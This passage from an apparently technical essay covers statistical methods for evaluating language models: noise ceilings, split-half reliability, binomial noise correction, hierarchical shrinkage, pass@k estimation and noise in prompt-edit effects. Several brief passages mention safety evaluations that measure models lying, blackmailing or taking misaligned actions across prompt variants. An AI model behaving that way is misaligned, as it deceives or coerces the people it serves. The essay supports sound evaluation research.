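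On ideology, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on data from 2024 correlated at 0.47 with half of the residents, whereas the two halves correlated with each other at only 0.35. The square root of 0.35, or 0.59, estimates the ceiling, which is the correlation that the noise-free ranking would have with one half. Dividing the model's correlation by this ceiling gives an estimated correlation of about 0.79 with the noise-free ranking. The full sample gives almost the same estimate, 0.78, from an observed correlation of 0.56 and a ceiling of 0.72.

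This explains how a model can do better than real respondents, but the result is weak evidence that this model understands ideology in Baltimore. Leaving out any one of six questions makes the result statistically insignificant. Ten of the 22 questions were also in the 2024 survey, so the fine-tuning data may have included earlier answers to them. The original GPT-4.1 reached only 0.03 on the same half-sample test, and a version tuned on 2025 data reached 0.09.

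The split correlation for ideology ranged from 0.05 to 0.60 over the middle 95% of divisions, so a single division could be misleading. Every division used the same questions and residents, so this range is not a confidence interval. When Bafna and colleagues resampled the questions instead, GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.71 for average answers had an interval of 0.34 to 0.90.

### A noise floor in the units of the rate

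*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* estimates a noise floor in the units of the measurement by repeating prompts. In the study, small models gave the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, first from a prompt containing only the evidence and then from one that also described the payoffs of acting or holding back. The payoffs carry no information about how likely the event is, so a coherent model should give the same probability both times. But at a temperature of 0.7, even a coherent model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

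To measure this variation, the researchers compared two answers to the same prompt. For the fine-tuned models, they got the second answers by rerunning 200 test prompts with a different seed. They divided the mean absolute difference between the two answers by √2, because both answers contain noise. If the errors are normally distributed, the result is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation of a single answer.

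The floor also has to match the comparison. Here the researchers compared a single answer given with the payoffs to the average of five given without them. If the two kinds of answer have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the expected absolute difference for a coherent model is

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5).

The squares of independent errors add, so the researchers subtract the squared floor from the squared average difference, set any negative result to zero, and take the square root. For example, an average difference of 0.20 with a floor of 0.12 leaves an excess of 0.16. Before fine-tuning, models that answered without written reasoning had an excess of 0.16 to 0.24, so their probabilities shifted by much more than sampling noise would produce. The researchers describe the floor as a reference and caution that subtracting it cannot recover the true size of the shift.

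Models that answered without reasoning tended to choose from a coarse grid of probabilities, and in about half of the repeated pairs the two answers were identical. The factor of 0.80 assumes a smooth normal distribution, so it is only approximate for such answers. The same caveat applies to measured rates.

For measured rates, the size of this problem depends on the true rate and the number of samples. At a true rate of 0.3 with ten samples, the average difference of 0.16 given earlier converts to a standard deviation of about 0.14, close to the exact 0.145. At a true rate of 0.05 with five samples, two measurements are identical 64% of the time, and the conversion gives 0.070 instead of the correct 0.097. Squaring the differences avoids the problem, because the average squared difference between two independent measurements is exactly twice the variance of one, whatever the grid. Half of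 that average estimates the noise variance, given enough pairs.

### Splitting training runs instead of responses

A split reveals only the kind of variation that differs between the two halves. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* divides training runs instead of responses.

The study covers two small base models and 18 further-trained versions of them, mostly produced by different groups. It tested each trained version 64 times on each competition mathematics problem and measured the gain in success rate from training. The main analysis used problems that the base models rarely solved, 156 for one model and 249 for the other. To test whether different runs improved on the same problems, the study split the independent runs into two halves, averaged the gains within each half and correlated the averages across problems. It did this for every possible split and applied the Spearman–Brown formula.

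The ceilings for gains averaged over all runs were 0.89 with five independent runs and 0.90 with eight. In a single run, only 28% and 36% of the variance in gains, respectively, was shared with other runs. Sampling noise accounted for another 5% and 7%, and the rest was specific to the run.

More sampling would therefore make a single run only slightly more predictable. On the first base model, a perfect predictor of the shared part would have a correlation of √0.28 = 0.53 with one run's gains, and removing all the sampling noise would raise this only to 0.54. Averaging over more runs raises the maximum correlation much further.

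Noise also does not explain why signals available before training predicted the gains poorly. The best signals correlated with the average gains at 0.52 and 0.45, against ceilings of 0.95 and 0.91 on the same problems. They explained 30% and 24% of the variance the runs shared.

The ceilings of 0.89 and 0.90 are somewhat too high because every run's gain subtracts the same estimate of the base model's success rate. When the two halves used separate estimates, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84. The conclusion still holds, but the drop is larger than the share of sampling noise in a single run might suggest, because averaging over runs does not reduce an error they all share.

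### Few units, few samples and negative correlations

A single context often has too few units to estimate reliability precisely. In the running example, if the errors are roughly normal, the estimate is negative in about 30% of experiments with ten units and ten responses per unit, even after averaging over all divisions. This falls to about 13% with 30 units and 1.5% with 100.

Reliability cannot be negative, but estimates of it can be, and papers handle these in different ways. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* sets the ceiling to zero, which amounts to assuming that no model could do better than chance. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026), which scores people's written answers, treats the reliability as undefined. For a single context, treating it as undefined is more accurate. A negative estimate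 from ten units is compatible with a ceiling of 0.54, so the data cannot determine whether a model could do better than chance.

Setting negative values to zero does more harm when an evaluator averages ceilings over many contexts, because it removes the chance underestimates that would offset the chance overestimates. If ten units all have the same true rate, no predictor can rank them, yet the ceiling estimated from ten responses per unit would still average about 0.2. The evaluator can largely avoid this bias by averaging the reliabilities across contexts, including negative values, and then taking the square root.

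Very small samples make the split correlation hard to detect. With two responses per unit, each half contains a single yes or no per unit, and the running example has a split correlation of 0.04. Distinguishing this from zero at two standard errors would take about 2,500 units. Rare behaviours can also leave the correlation undefined, because a half may contain no successes. If ten units all have a true rate of 0.05, at least one of two five-response halves will contain no successes in any unit about 15% of the time. Dropping those splits would favour the ones in which both halves happened to contain successes.

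Noise also differs between units, because their true rates differ and some may have fewer valid responses. The formula still holds as long as the evaluator splits each unit's responses in half, because each half then has twice the noise variance of the full set. The result is an average over the units in the context, so it does not show how reliable any particular unit's rate is.

### Which estimators are biased, and in which direction

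Maier and colleagues derived the errors of several common estimators and checked them on simulated brain recordings, for which they knew the true ceiling. They also compared the pattern of errors with three real datasets of brain scans and electrical recordings. Their units are images or moments in a film, and their resamples are repeated viewings or different viewers.

Maier and colleagues also examined a method that needs no splitting. It estimates the noise variance of the average from how much each unit's repeats vary, then subtracts that from the total variance. When repeats differ only by random noise of constant size, both methods recover the true ceiling given enough units. Maier and colleagues recommend the variance method, particularly for an odd number of repeats, which cannot be divided equally. The variance among repeats has to be calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. With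 five responses per unit, using n would understate the noise variance by 20% and make the ceiling too high.

| Situation | Error in the estimated ceiling | Example with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats differ systematically | Too low, by an amount that shrinks as 1/n | A provider updates the model halfway through sampling |
| Repeats share errors | Too high | A cache or reused seed returns the same responses |
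| True differences are small and units are few | Often too high, once negative values become zero | An evaluator tests ten minor edits to one prompt |

The first problem is serious in neuroscience, where repeats often come from different people. Maier and colleagues point out that the true ceiling could then lie anywhere between the estimate and 1. They recommend reporting a model's score as a range, from the uncorrected value to the value divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. When the repeats are resamples of a fixed prompt, the main risk is that the model or the grader changes during the experiment.

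The bias from small true differences also shrinks slowly as the number of units grows. In the worst case under Maier and colleagues' bounds, halving it would take sixteen times as many units. In their simulations, the bias appeared when there were few repeats and a low ceiling, and disappeared as the number of repeats grew.

Two further estimators correlate single responses with an average. In the running example, a perfect predictor would correlate with single yes-or-no responses at 0.20. Correlating one response per unit with the average of the other nine gives 0.10, which is too low because that average is noisy. Correlating the same response with the average of all ten gives 0.37, which is too high because that average includes the response. Maier and colleagues show that, when all repeats are equally noisy, the two estimates approach the true value from below and above as the number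 of repeats grows.

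## Using the binomial model to estimate noise and choose the number of samples

Splitting the responses works whatever form the noise takes. For yes-or-no responses, the binomial model gives the variance of the observed proportion of yeses as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the probability of a yes and n is the number of responses. An evaluator can therefore estimate the noise from the counts and subtract it. The same formula can be used to calculate how many samples a comparison needs.

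### Subtracting the noise variance

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to use the measured rate m in its place. On average this makes the noise look slightly too small. Because the expected value of m² is p² + p(1 − p)/n,

E[m(1 − m)] = p(1 − p) × (n − 1)/n.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias:

estimated Var(p) = Var(m) − average of m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

Suppose ten units with ten responses each show the behaviour 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 times. The measured rates have a variance of 0.0333. The average of m(1 − m) is 0.22, so the estimated noise variance is 0.22/9 = 0.0244. Subtracting this leaves an estimated true variance of 0.0089, which gives a reliability of 0.27 and a ceiling of 0.52, close to the running example's 0.29 and 0.54. Dividing by n = 10 instead of n − 1 = 9 would give a ceiling of 0.58.

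Wang tested this correction on a mathematics benchmark with 1,000 recorded answers per question, and treated the rates from those answers as the true rates. He used five answers per question to estimate how much the gap between two models' true rates varied across questions. Without the correction, the typical error was about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions, because adding questions does not reduce a bias present in every question.

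A similar correction for the number of questions increased the error in tests, and Wang advises against it. The choice hardly matters with hundreds of questions, but with the ten units in the example, dividing by 10 instead of 9 when computing Var(m) lowers the estimated true variance from 0.0089 to 0.0056.

Subtracting the noise term gives exactly the same result as averaging the covariance between halves over every possible split. Units can have different numbers of responses, provided each unit's noise term uses its own n. Negative estimates and duplicate responses cause the same problems as they do with splitting.

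### The intraclass correlation

Statisticians often express the same information as an intraclass correlation, ρ, the correlation between two responses to the same unit. It equals Var(p)/[μ(1 − μ)], where μ is the mean rate, so it is also the reliability of a measurement with n = 1. In the running example, ρ = 0.010/0.25 = 0.04.

*When More Sampling Hurts* estimates it with the standard formula

ρ = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (n − 1) × MSW].

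Here MSB, the mean square between units, is n × Var(m), and MSW, the mean square within units, is the average of n × m(1 − m)/(n − 1). For the ten counts above, MSB is 0.333 and MSW is 0.244, so ρ is 0.035. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 10 then gives the reliability of 0.27.

*When More Sampling Hurts* reports intraclass correlations between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama models on two mathematics benchmarks. With ten samples per problem, these correlations imply reliabilities of 0.87 to 0.94, compared with 0.29 in the running example. Benchmark problems range from trivial to nearly impossible, so a few attempts are enough to tell many of them apart. Edits to a single prompt may differ much less in their effects.

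The paper recommends about two samples per problem for estimating a model's average score. A high intraclass correlation makes repeated attempts at one problem redundant for estimating the average, and also makes the problems easy to rank. But ranking units with an intraclass correlation of 0.04 takes many more samples.

### Simulating the noise, and why raw rates mislead

A parametric bootstrap estimates the ceiling by simulation. The evaluator treats a set of rates as the true rates, simulates two sets of counts from them, correlates the resulting rates, and repeats. The average correlation estimates the reliability, and its square root estimates the ceiling.

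Blandfort and Pawar set their ceilings by simulating 300 pairs of data sets for each combination of model and evaluation, using the measured rate and number of samples in every condition. Their cut-off for noisy combinations was a reliability of 0.5, and they required at least three usable conditions. They first applied the cut-off to the lower end of the confidence interval instead of the estimate, but abandoned this because it excluded combinations with high ceilings merely for having few conditions.

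The choice of rates to simulate from matters a great deal. If the evaluator simulates from the measured rates directly, the simulation counts the noise already in them as real variation and adds new noise on top. With V for the true variance and B for the noise variance, the simulated reliability is about

(V + B) / [V + B + B(n − 1)/n].

In the running example this is 0.034/(0.034 + 0.0216) = 0.61, which gives a ceiling of 0.78 instead of 0.54. A perfect predictor would then appear to reach only 69% of that ceiling. The table shows the error for ten samples per unit and many units.

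| True reliability | Correct ceiling | Ceiling simulated from raw rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

If every unit has the same true rate, the simulated reliability is n/(2n − 1), which is always above one half. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore let through many data sets that contain no signal. Blandfort and Pawar describe no step that removes noise from the rates before simulating. Their filter excluded six combinations whose rates varied, with ceilings between 0.50 and 0.70. But if they simulated from the raw rates, some of the remaining ceilings are too high, and predictors compared with them look worse than they should.

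A reader who knows n can undo the inflation when it is the same for every unit. If R* is the reliability simulated from raw rates, the corrected value is

R = 1 − (1/R* − 1) × n/(n − 1).

For R* = 0.61 and n = 10, this gives 0.29.

The better remedy is to shrink the rates towards their mean before simulating. Multiplying each unit's distance from the mean by √R gives the rates the same variance V as the true rates, and the simulation then gives a ceiling of 0.54. Multiplying by R instead gives the best guess for each unit, but it makes the rates too similar and lowers the ceiling to 0.33. Evaluators can also draw the rates from a distribution fitted to the counts.

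Simulation is useful for scores that have no simple formula, such as rank correlations, and for showing how much results vary when a context has few units. It adds nothing to a simple estimate of the ceiling, because the shrinkage already requires R.

### Borrowing information from other units

If the other units have rates around 0.5, a measured rate of 0.9 from ten samples is more likely to be too high than too low. Hierarchical models account for this by assuming that the true rates come from a common distribution and estimating that distribution from all the units together.

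The usual choice for rates is a beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. Its mean is μ = a/(a + b) and its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). The sum a + b is the concentration, and a higher concentration means more similar rates. If a unit shows k successes in n responses, the best estimate of its true rate is the posterior mean,

(a + k)/(a + b + n).

The prior distribution thus acts like a + b earlier responses, of which a were successes. The running example, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.10, corresponds to a = b = 12. A unit with nine successes in ten responses gets an estimate of 21/34 = 0.62. The reliability is the weight on the unit's own data, n/(a + b + n) = 10/34 = 0.29.

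*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses such a model to compare 100 candidate skills (reusable instructions for an AI agent), because raw success counts from a handful of tests were too noisy to rank them. It estimates the mean and the concentration from the pooled outcomes. One way to estimate the concentration, a + b, is to set it equal to 1/ρ − 1, which gives 27.5 for the ten counts above. The estimate for the unit with eight successes is then 0.58.

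Shrinkage greatly reduces the average error. In the running example, the root-mean-square error is 0.155 for raw rates from ten samples and 0.084 for posterior means. Assigning every unit the average rate of 0.5 gives an error of 0.10, so the raw rates are less accurate than an estimate that ignores the differences between units.

However, if every unit has the same number of samples, shrinkage moves all the estimates towards the mean by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the units' order or their correlation with a prediction. It therefore can't correct attenuation. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) proved that, with a uniform prior, Bayesian estimates likewise rank models exactly as their average scores do. On four mathematics competitions, either method's ranking after ten trials per question had a Kendall rank correlation above 0.90 with the ranking after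 80.

Hariri and colleagues also simulated a prior taken from an older version of each model. Adding one to four old results per question improved the ranking when the new version had only a few trials. Adding eight or sixteen made the ranking worse once the new version had more trials, because the old results outweighed the new ones.

When sample sizes differ, pooling shifts the estimates with the least data the most. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions, in which a hierarchical model reduces the extra variability of the smallest task. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) pools more aggressively, grouping prompts by similarity of meaning and assuming that all prompts in a group share one success probability. That assumption may suit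 near-duplicate exam questions, but for edits of a single prompt it would rule out the differences being studied.

Ordinary shrinkage can hide such differences too. Suppose one edit in the running example has a true rate of 0.9. With ten samples, its posterior mean averages 0.62, and even ten successes out of ten would give only 0.65. In safety research, that edit may be the one the evaluator was looking for. The shrinkage is still reasonable, because if all ten edits came from the common distribution, at least one would show nine or more successes in about 23% of experiments. More samples of the suspicious edit resolve the question. If it shows 90 successes in 100, its posterior mean rises to 0.82.

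### Predicting repeated success from a few trials

Much of the recent work on these models concerns pass@k, the probability that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the probability that it succeeds every time. Estimating either from a measured success rate raises the same difficulty as the bootstrap. If a model's true success rate on a task is 0.95, it will pass all five trials of a small test 77% of the time. Plugging in the measured rate of 1 then predicts certain success, although the model has only a 4.6% chance of 60 successes in a row.

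The error appears even at k = 2. In the running example, the average chance of two successes is μ² + V = 0.26. Using measured rates from ten samples gives 0.284 on average, because the variance of the measured rates includes sampling noise.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fitted mixtures of beta distributions to the counts and calculated these probabilities from the fit. They took five trials per task from records of 80 and predicted results for 60 attempts. They compared the predictions with estimates from all 80 trials, averaging the errors for pass^60 and for the mean of pass@1 to pass@60:

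| Tasks | Error with measured rates | Error with fitted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (30 tasks) | 12.90 points | 4.84 points |
| Competition mathematics (30–53 tasks) | 14.77 points | 6.55 points |
| Science questions (3,600 tasks) | 13.65 points | 1.42 points |

The science set gained most and had by far the most tasks from which to learn the distribution, though its models and difficulty also differed. One beta distribution was enough in every science fit with five trials. The mixture had an advantage only when extrapolating to more attempts than trials. With no more attempts than trials, an unbiased direct estimate beat it in all six comparisons. Small task sets also left a lot of uncertainty. With 30 tasks and five trials each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, and they contained the 80-trial value for all 20 models.

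Tironi and colleagues also treated prompt templates as the units and estimated the distribution of a model's accuracy across them. With 300 graded responses on the MMLU exam, their estimate was off by an average of 3.68 points, compared with 8.53 for an item-response model using the same responses. Their method does not account for some questions being harder than others whatever the template.

Fitting the model to counts rather than measured rates matters when each problem has few samples. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that fits a scaled beta distribution to the measured rates. With few samples per problem, the fitted distribution is too wide, for the same reason that simulating from raw rates inflates a ceiling.

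Methods for calculating error bars for these metrics have also improved. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argued that a pass@k score for a whole dataset needs a hierarchical Bayesian model, and found it unclear how to construct a conventional interval. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) have since derived exact sampling variances for the standard estimators of pass@k and pass^k in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

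### Prediction noise and data noise

Which variance counts as noise depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Wang considers a score obtained by choosing a question at random and sampling one answer. Its variance, μ(1 − μ), is the variance of the true rates plus the average of p(1 − p). Wang calls the first term data noise, because a different selection of questions would have given a different average, and the second prediction noise, because it comes from sampling different answers to the same question. Both terms add error to an estimate of a model's average over all possible questions, but someone testing whether a predictor can tell the units apart would treat the first as signal.

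Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average over M tasks with N runs each as [Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)/N]/M. More runs shrink only the second term, which comes from sampling answers. In the running example, ten units with ten samples each give a standard error of 0.058 for the average over all units of that kind. Unlimited sampling of the same ten units would reduce it only to 0.032. If the question concerns just those ten units, the standard error is 0.049 with ten samples each and falls toward zero as the number of samples grows.

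Wang measured both kinds of noise across many model pairs and found that the true rates across benchmark questions roughly follow a beta distribution with a = μ and b = 1 − μ. Its concentration is 1, so many questions have rates near 0 or 1, and each kind of noise accounts for half of μ(1 − μ). This implies an intraclass correlation of 0.5, in the middle of the range that *When More Sampling Hurts* measured.

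The rule also predicts the noise when two models answer the same questions. If their true rates match on every question, the data noise cancels in the difference and the prediction noise doubles. The variance is then μ(1 − μ) when each model answers each question once. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, comparing two models question by question reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8. Also averaging many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

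On the code benchmark CRUXEval, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang also reports exceptions to the beta rule, including multiple-choice exams on which models score close to chance. All the data come from tests of correctness. A concentration of 1 is not a safe assumption for the rates of lying or blackmail across edits to one scenario, since the running example has a concentration of 24.

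Counts for individual questions also estimate the prediction noise much better than overall scores do. Some evaluators run a whole benchmark five times and take the variance of the five averages. In Wang's example with 100 questions, that estimate has about 500 times the variance of one that averages the variance within each question.

### How many samples a comparison needs

Solving the reliability formula for n gives

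n = [average of p(1 − p) / V] × R/(1 − R).

The running example needs (0.24/0.010) × 4 = 96 samples per unit to reach a reliability of 0.8, which corresponds to a ceiling of 0.89. If the true rates follow a beta distribution, the ratio in square brackets equals the distribution's concentration, which is therefore also the number of samples per unit that gives a reliability of 0.5.

| Units compared | n for R = 0.5 | n for R = 0.8 | n for R = 0.9 |
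|---|---|---|---|
| One context, mean 0.5, SD 0.10 | 24 | 96 | 216 |
| One context, mean 0.5, SD 0.20 | 6 | 21 | 48 |
| One context, rare behaviour, mean 0.05, SD 0.03 | 52 | 208 | 466 |
| Pooled contexts, mean 0.5, SD 0.30 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Benchmark questions under Wang's beta rule | 1 | 4 | 9 |

A sample size that is large enough for benchmark questions can therefore be far too small for edits to one prompt. Doubling the spread of the true rates cuts the number of responses needed by more than three quarters, so choosing edits whose rates differ more can save more responses than any refinement of the statistics.

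V is unknown in advance, and a pilot with ten units is too small to estimate it reliably. The ten counts above give an estimated ratio of 27.5, and so 110 samples for a reliability of 0.8. But in the running example, the variance of ten measured rates has a standard error of about 0.016, which is larger than the true variance of 0.010. It is safer to choose the smallest spread of true rates that would matter in practice and calculate n from that.

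Prompts do not all need the same number of samples. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) models each prompt's rate with a separate beta distribution and uses these distributions to choose which prompt to sample next. In its four case studies, this took fewer samples than sampling every prompt equally.

### When the behaviour never appears

For rare behaviours, an evaluator may see no successes at all. The formula m(1 − m)/(n − 1) then gives zero noise, and the usual normal-approximation interval shrinks to a point. A true rate of zero is only one of many possibilities. The chance of no successes in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the data leave plausible at 95% confidence:

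p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This approximation is the rule of three. Zero successes in 100 samples rule out rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 samples. With few samples, it is better to use the exact formula, which gives an upper limit of 26% for ten samples and 45% for five.

In Blandfort and Pawar's study, five models or settings showed no misaligned action in any of 24 conditions of one evaluation, with 20 samples per condition. For each model or setting, the 480 responses put the average rate below about 0.6%. But the 20 samples for a single condition only put its rate below 14%, so one condition could still be much riskier than the others.

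A Bayesian estimate stays above zero even when there are no successes, but it depends heavily on the prior. After no successes in ten samples, a uniform prior gives an estimate of 8.3%, while a prior fitted to a context with a mean rate of 5% and a standard deviation of 3% gives 4.2%.

Some statistical models add a group of tasks whose true rate is exactly zero (zero inflation). Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues found this particularly informative for coding tasks where many success rates were near zero, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. The assumption needs more care for a dangerous behaviour, because n samples cannot distinguish a rate of zero from one far below 1/n.

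## Noise in the effect of changing a prompt

Many claims about a single prompt are about the effect of changing it, for example that an added sentence made the model lie more often or that a reworded instruction made it refuse less. Sampling noise can make such a change appear to have an effect when it has none, whereas in a correlation it mostly hides relationships that exist.

A measured change is the difference between two measured rates, so it contains two sampling errors. If the true rate is p before the edit and q after it, and an evaluator samples each version n times, then

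Var(measured change) = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/n.

With p = q = 0.5 and n = 20, the variance is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.158, or 15.8 percentage points. An edit with no effect will appear to move the rate by 20 points or more about 27% of the time. The evaluator needs about 390 samples of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 10 points near p = 0.5, at the usual 5% significance level.

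### The floor under absolute changes

Over many prompts, the errors in signed changes cancel, and the average approaches the true average effect. An evaluator who wants to know how strongly an edit affects a model in either direction will average the absolute changes instead, and absolute errors cannot cancel. With the factor of √(2/π) for normally distributed errors, the example gives

expected absolute change = 0.158 × 0.798 = 0.126.

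The average absolute change is about 12.6 points (12.5 if calculated from the binomial distribution), even though the edit has no effect on any prompt. Adding prompts makes this estimate more precise but does not lower the floor. Halving the floor takes four times as many samples per prompt.

The floor is lower for prompts with rates near 0 or 1. With 20 samples on each side, it is 5.1 points at a true rate of 0.05 or 0.95, and 1.7 points at 0.01 or 0.99. Two sets of prompts can therefore have very different floors with the same number of samples, so differences between their raw absolute changes partly reflect how close their rates are to 0.5.

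### Picking the largest change

Evaluators often try many edits to a prompt and report the one that worked best. Suppose ten edits all leave the true rate of a behaviour at 0.5, and the evaluator samples each edited prompt 20 times. The measured rates have a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points, and the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate. The best edit will therefore seem to raise the rate by about 17 points, or about 28 points if the evaluator tries 100 edits.

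Choosing the edit with the highest measured rate also exaggerates real effects. In the running example, the edited prompts' true rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If an evaluator measures ten edits with 20 samples each, the highest measured rate averages 23 points above the mean, but the true rate of that edit averages only 10 points above it. The chosen edit is probably better than average, but sampling noise probably also raised its measured rate.

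An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the edit on one set of responses and measuring its effect on another. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the fresh responses, so their average is unbiased for whichever edit the evaluator chose. In the running example, they would show a rise of about 10 points. This works only if the second set plays no part in the choice. An evaluator who switches to the runner-up after a disappointing result has used the second set to choose, and needs a third to measure the effect.

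In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) searched for combinations of irrelevant cues, such as typos, that push a model towards one answer. In the full version of their procedure, they screened the candidates with fresh responses, retested the best two with more, and reported the winner's rate from another 100. The final set of responses matters because the winner's screening rate tends to overstate its true rate. If 40 candidates all had a true rate of 0.5 and each was screened with 48 responses, the highest observed rate would be about 0.66.

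The same check can test a whole class of findings. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied how 67 behaviours change when a model is steered by adding a direction to its internal activations. They found pairs in which steering towards one behaviour increased the other, while steering towards the second decreased the first. To check that these opposite signs were not chance errors, they picked the pairs using half of their prompts and looked for the same signs in the other half. The signs matched for 99%, 99% and 92% of the pairs in three models. Because the halves contained different prompts, the test covers variation between prompts as well as between responses.

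### How irrelevant text changes individual answers

Zhang and colleagues focus on both absolute changes and selected extremes in their study of irrelevant text. They took up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They used ten irrelevant contexts of about 10,000 tokens each, made of random letter strings such as "grfogdm".

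Eight models answered at a temperature of 1, without written reasoning or, where a model did not allow that, with the least it permitted. Each model answered each question 20 times without added text and twice after each of the ten contexts, which gave 20 trials on each side. For question i, the change Δᵢ is the average accuracy over the ten contexts minus the accuracy without context. From these changes the study calculates two measures:

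- Instability is the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average fall in accuracy among the 10% of questions with the most negative Δᵢ.

(Because Δᵢ averages over contexts, instability misses any case in which one context helps with a question as much as another hurts.)

Noise raises both measures. To find out by how much, Zhang and colleagues simulated experiments in which the context had no effect. For each question they drew responses at random, with replacement, from the 20 given without context, and formed from them a pretend baseline and ten pretend context groups. They repeated this 1,000 times, calculated both measures each time, and subtracted the averages from the observed values. The results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points, were:

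| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability, raw | Instability, adjusted | Worst tail, raw | Worst tail, adjusted | Worst tail, separate trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 30.7 | 19.7 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 29.9 | 15.9 | 20.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 35.2 | 21.4 | 26.3 |
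| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 27.8 | 15.3 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

Average accuracy hardly changed for most models, though accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others. Noise made up about half of GPT-5.5's raw figures but less than a fifth of Mistral's. The noise floors for instability on MMLU-Pro were 1.6 to 3.3 points, far below the 12.6 points in the coin-flip example, because the models got most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

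The largest adjusted values came from GPQA, where instability reached 13.6 points for Gemini and worst-tail degradation reached 53.2 points for Mistral. Much of Gemini's instability was improvement, since its average accuracy rose by 8.5 points. On the same benchmark, noise could explain nearly all of gpt-oss-120b's raw instability, which was 6.6 points (95% interval 5.2 to 8.2) compared with a noise floor of 5.3.

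Sampling noise alone does not explain the effect. Zhang and colleagues also ran some models themselves and read the probability of the correct option directly, which involves no sampling noise. Shorter irrelevant contexts still moved that probability by an average of 3.7 to 8.4 points on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step before answering reduced its adjusted worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

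The study offers only weak evidence that irrelevant text affects a small, vulnerable group of questions. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of the total absolute change. But the floors for MMLU-Pro imply that these two tails would hold 85% or more of the change even if the text had no effect, because questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute none.

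Selection also affects the study's analysis of errors. The researchers had a model classify the mistakes behind every change of more than 20 points in GPT-5.4's accuracy and found, for example, that 62% of the errors introduced on MMLU-Pro were miscalculations. A question with a true rate of 0.5 passes that threshold by chance 15% of the time, so GPT-5.4 may make some of the mistakes classified as introduced by the context just as often without it.

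### Why subtracting the floor does not recover the effect

Zhang and colleagues warn that their adjusted figures correct for the noise floor and are not unbiased estimates of the effect. The reason is that true changes and errors do not simply add once one takes absolute values. If the true change is δ and the error is e, then

average of |δ + e| ≤ |δ| + average of |e|,

and the two sides are equal only if the error never has the opposite sign to the change. Sampling errors go both ways, so when there is a real change the left side is smaller, and subtracting the full floor removes too much.

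Subtracting the noise floor removes a larger proportion of small effects than of large ones. With a baseline rate of 0.5 and 20 samples on each side, a context that raises the true rate to 0.6 produces an average measured absolute change of 15.0 percentage points. Subtracting the floor of 12.6 points leaves only about 2 of the true 10. If the context raises the rate to 0.8, the measured change averages 30.2 points, very close to the true 30, and subtracting the floor makes the estimate about 12 points too low.

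A smaller error in the opposite direction makes the simulated floor too low. If a model answers a question correctly in all 20 baseline trials, resampling those trials produces no variation, even if the true rate of correct answers is 0.99. At that rate, the simulated floor averages 1.0 point when it should be 1.7. Over a whole benchmark, the floor is roughly 7% to 10% too low if the rates follow the beta distribution that Wang found.

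The floor is also an average, so about half of all experiments would come out above it even if there were no effect. An adjusted instability slightly greater than zero is therefore not evidence of a real effect.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate the worst tail without subtraction. They split the baseline trials and the context trials in half and calculated each question's change in each half. They picked the 10% of questions with the worst change in one half and measured the average fall for those questions in the other. They then swapped the halves, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. The last column of the table shows these averages.

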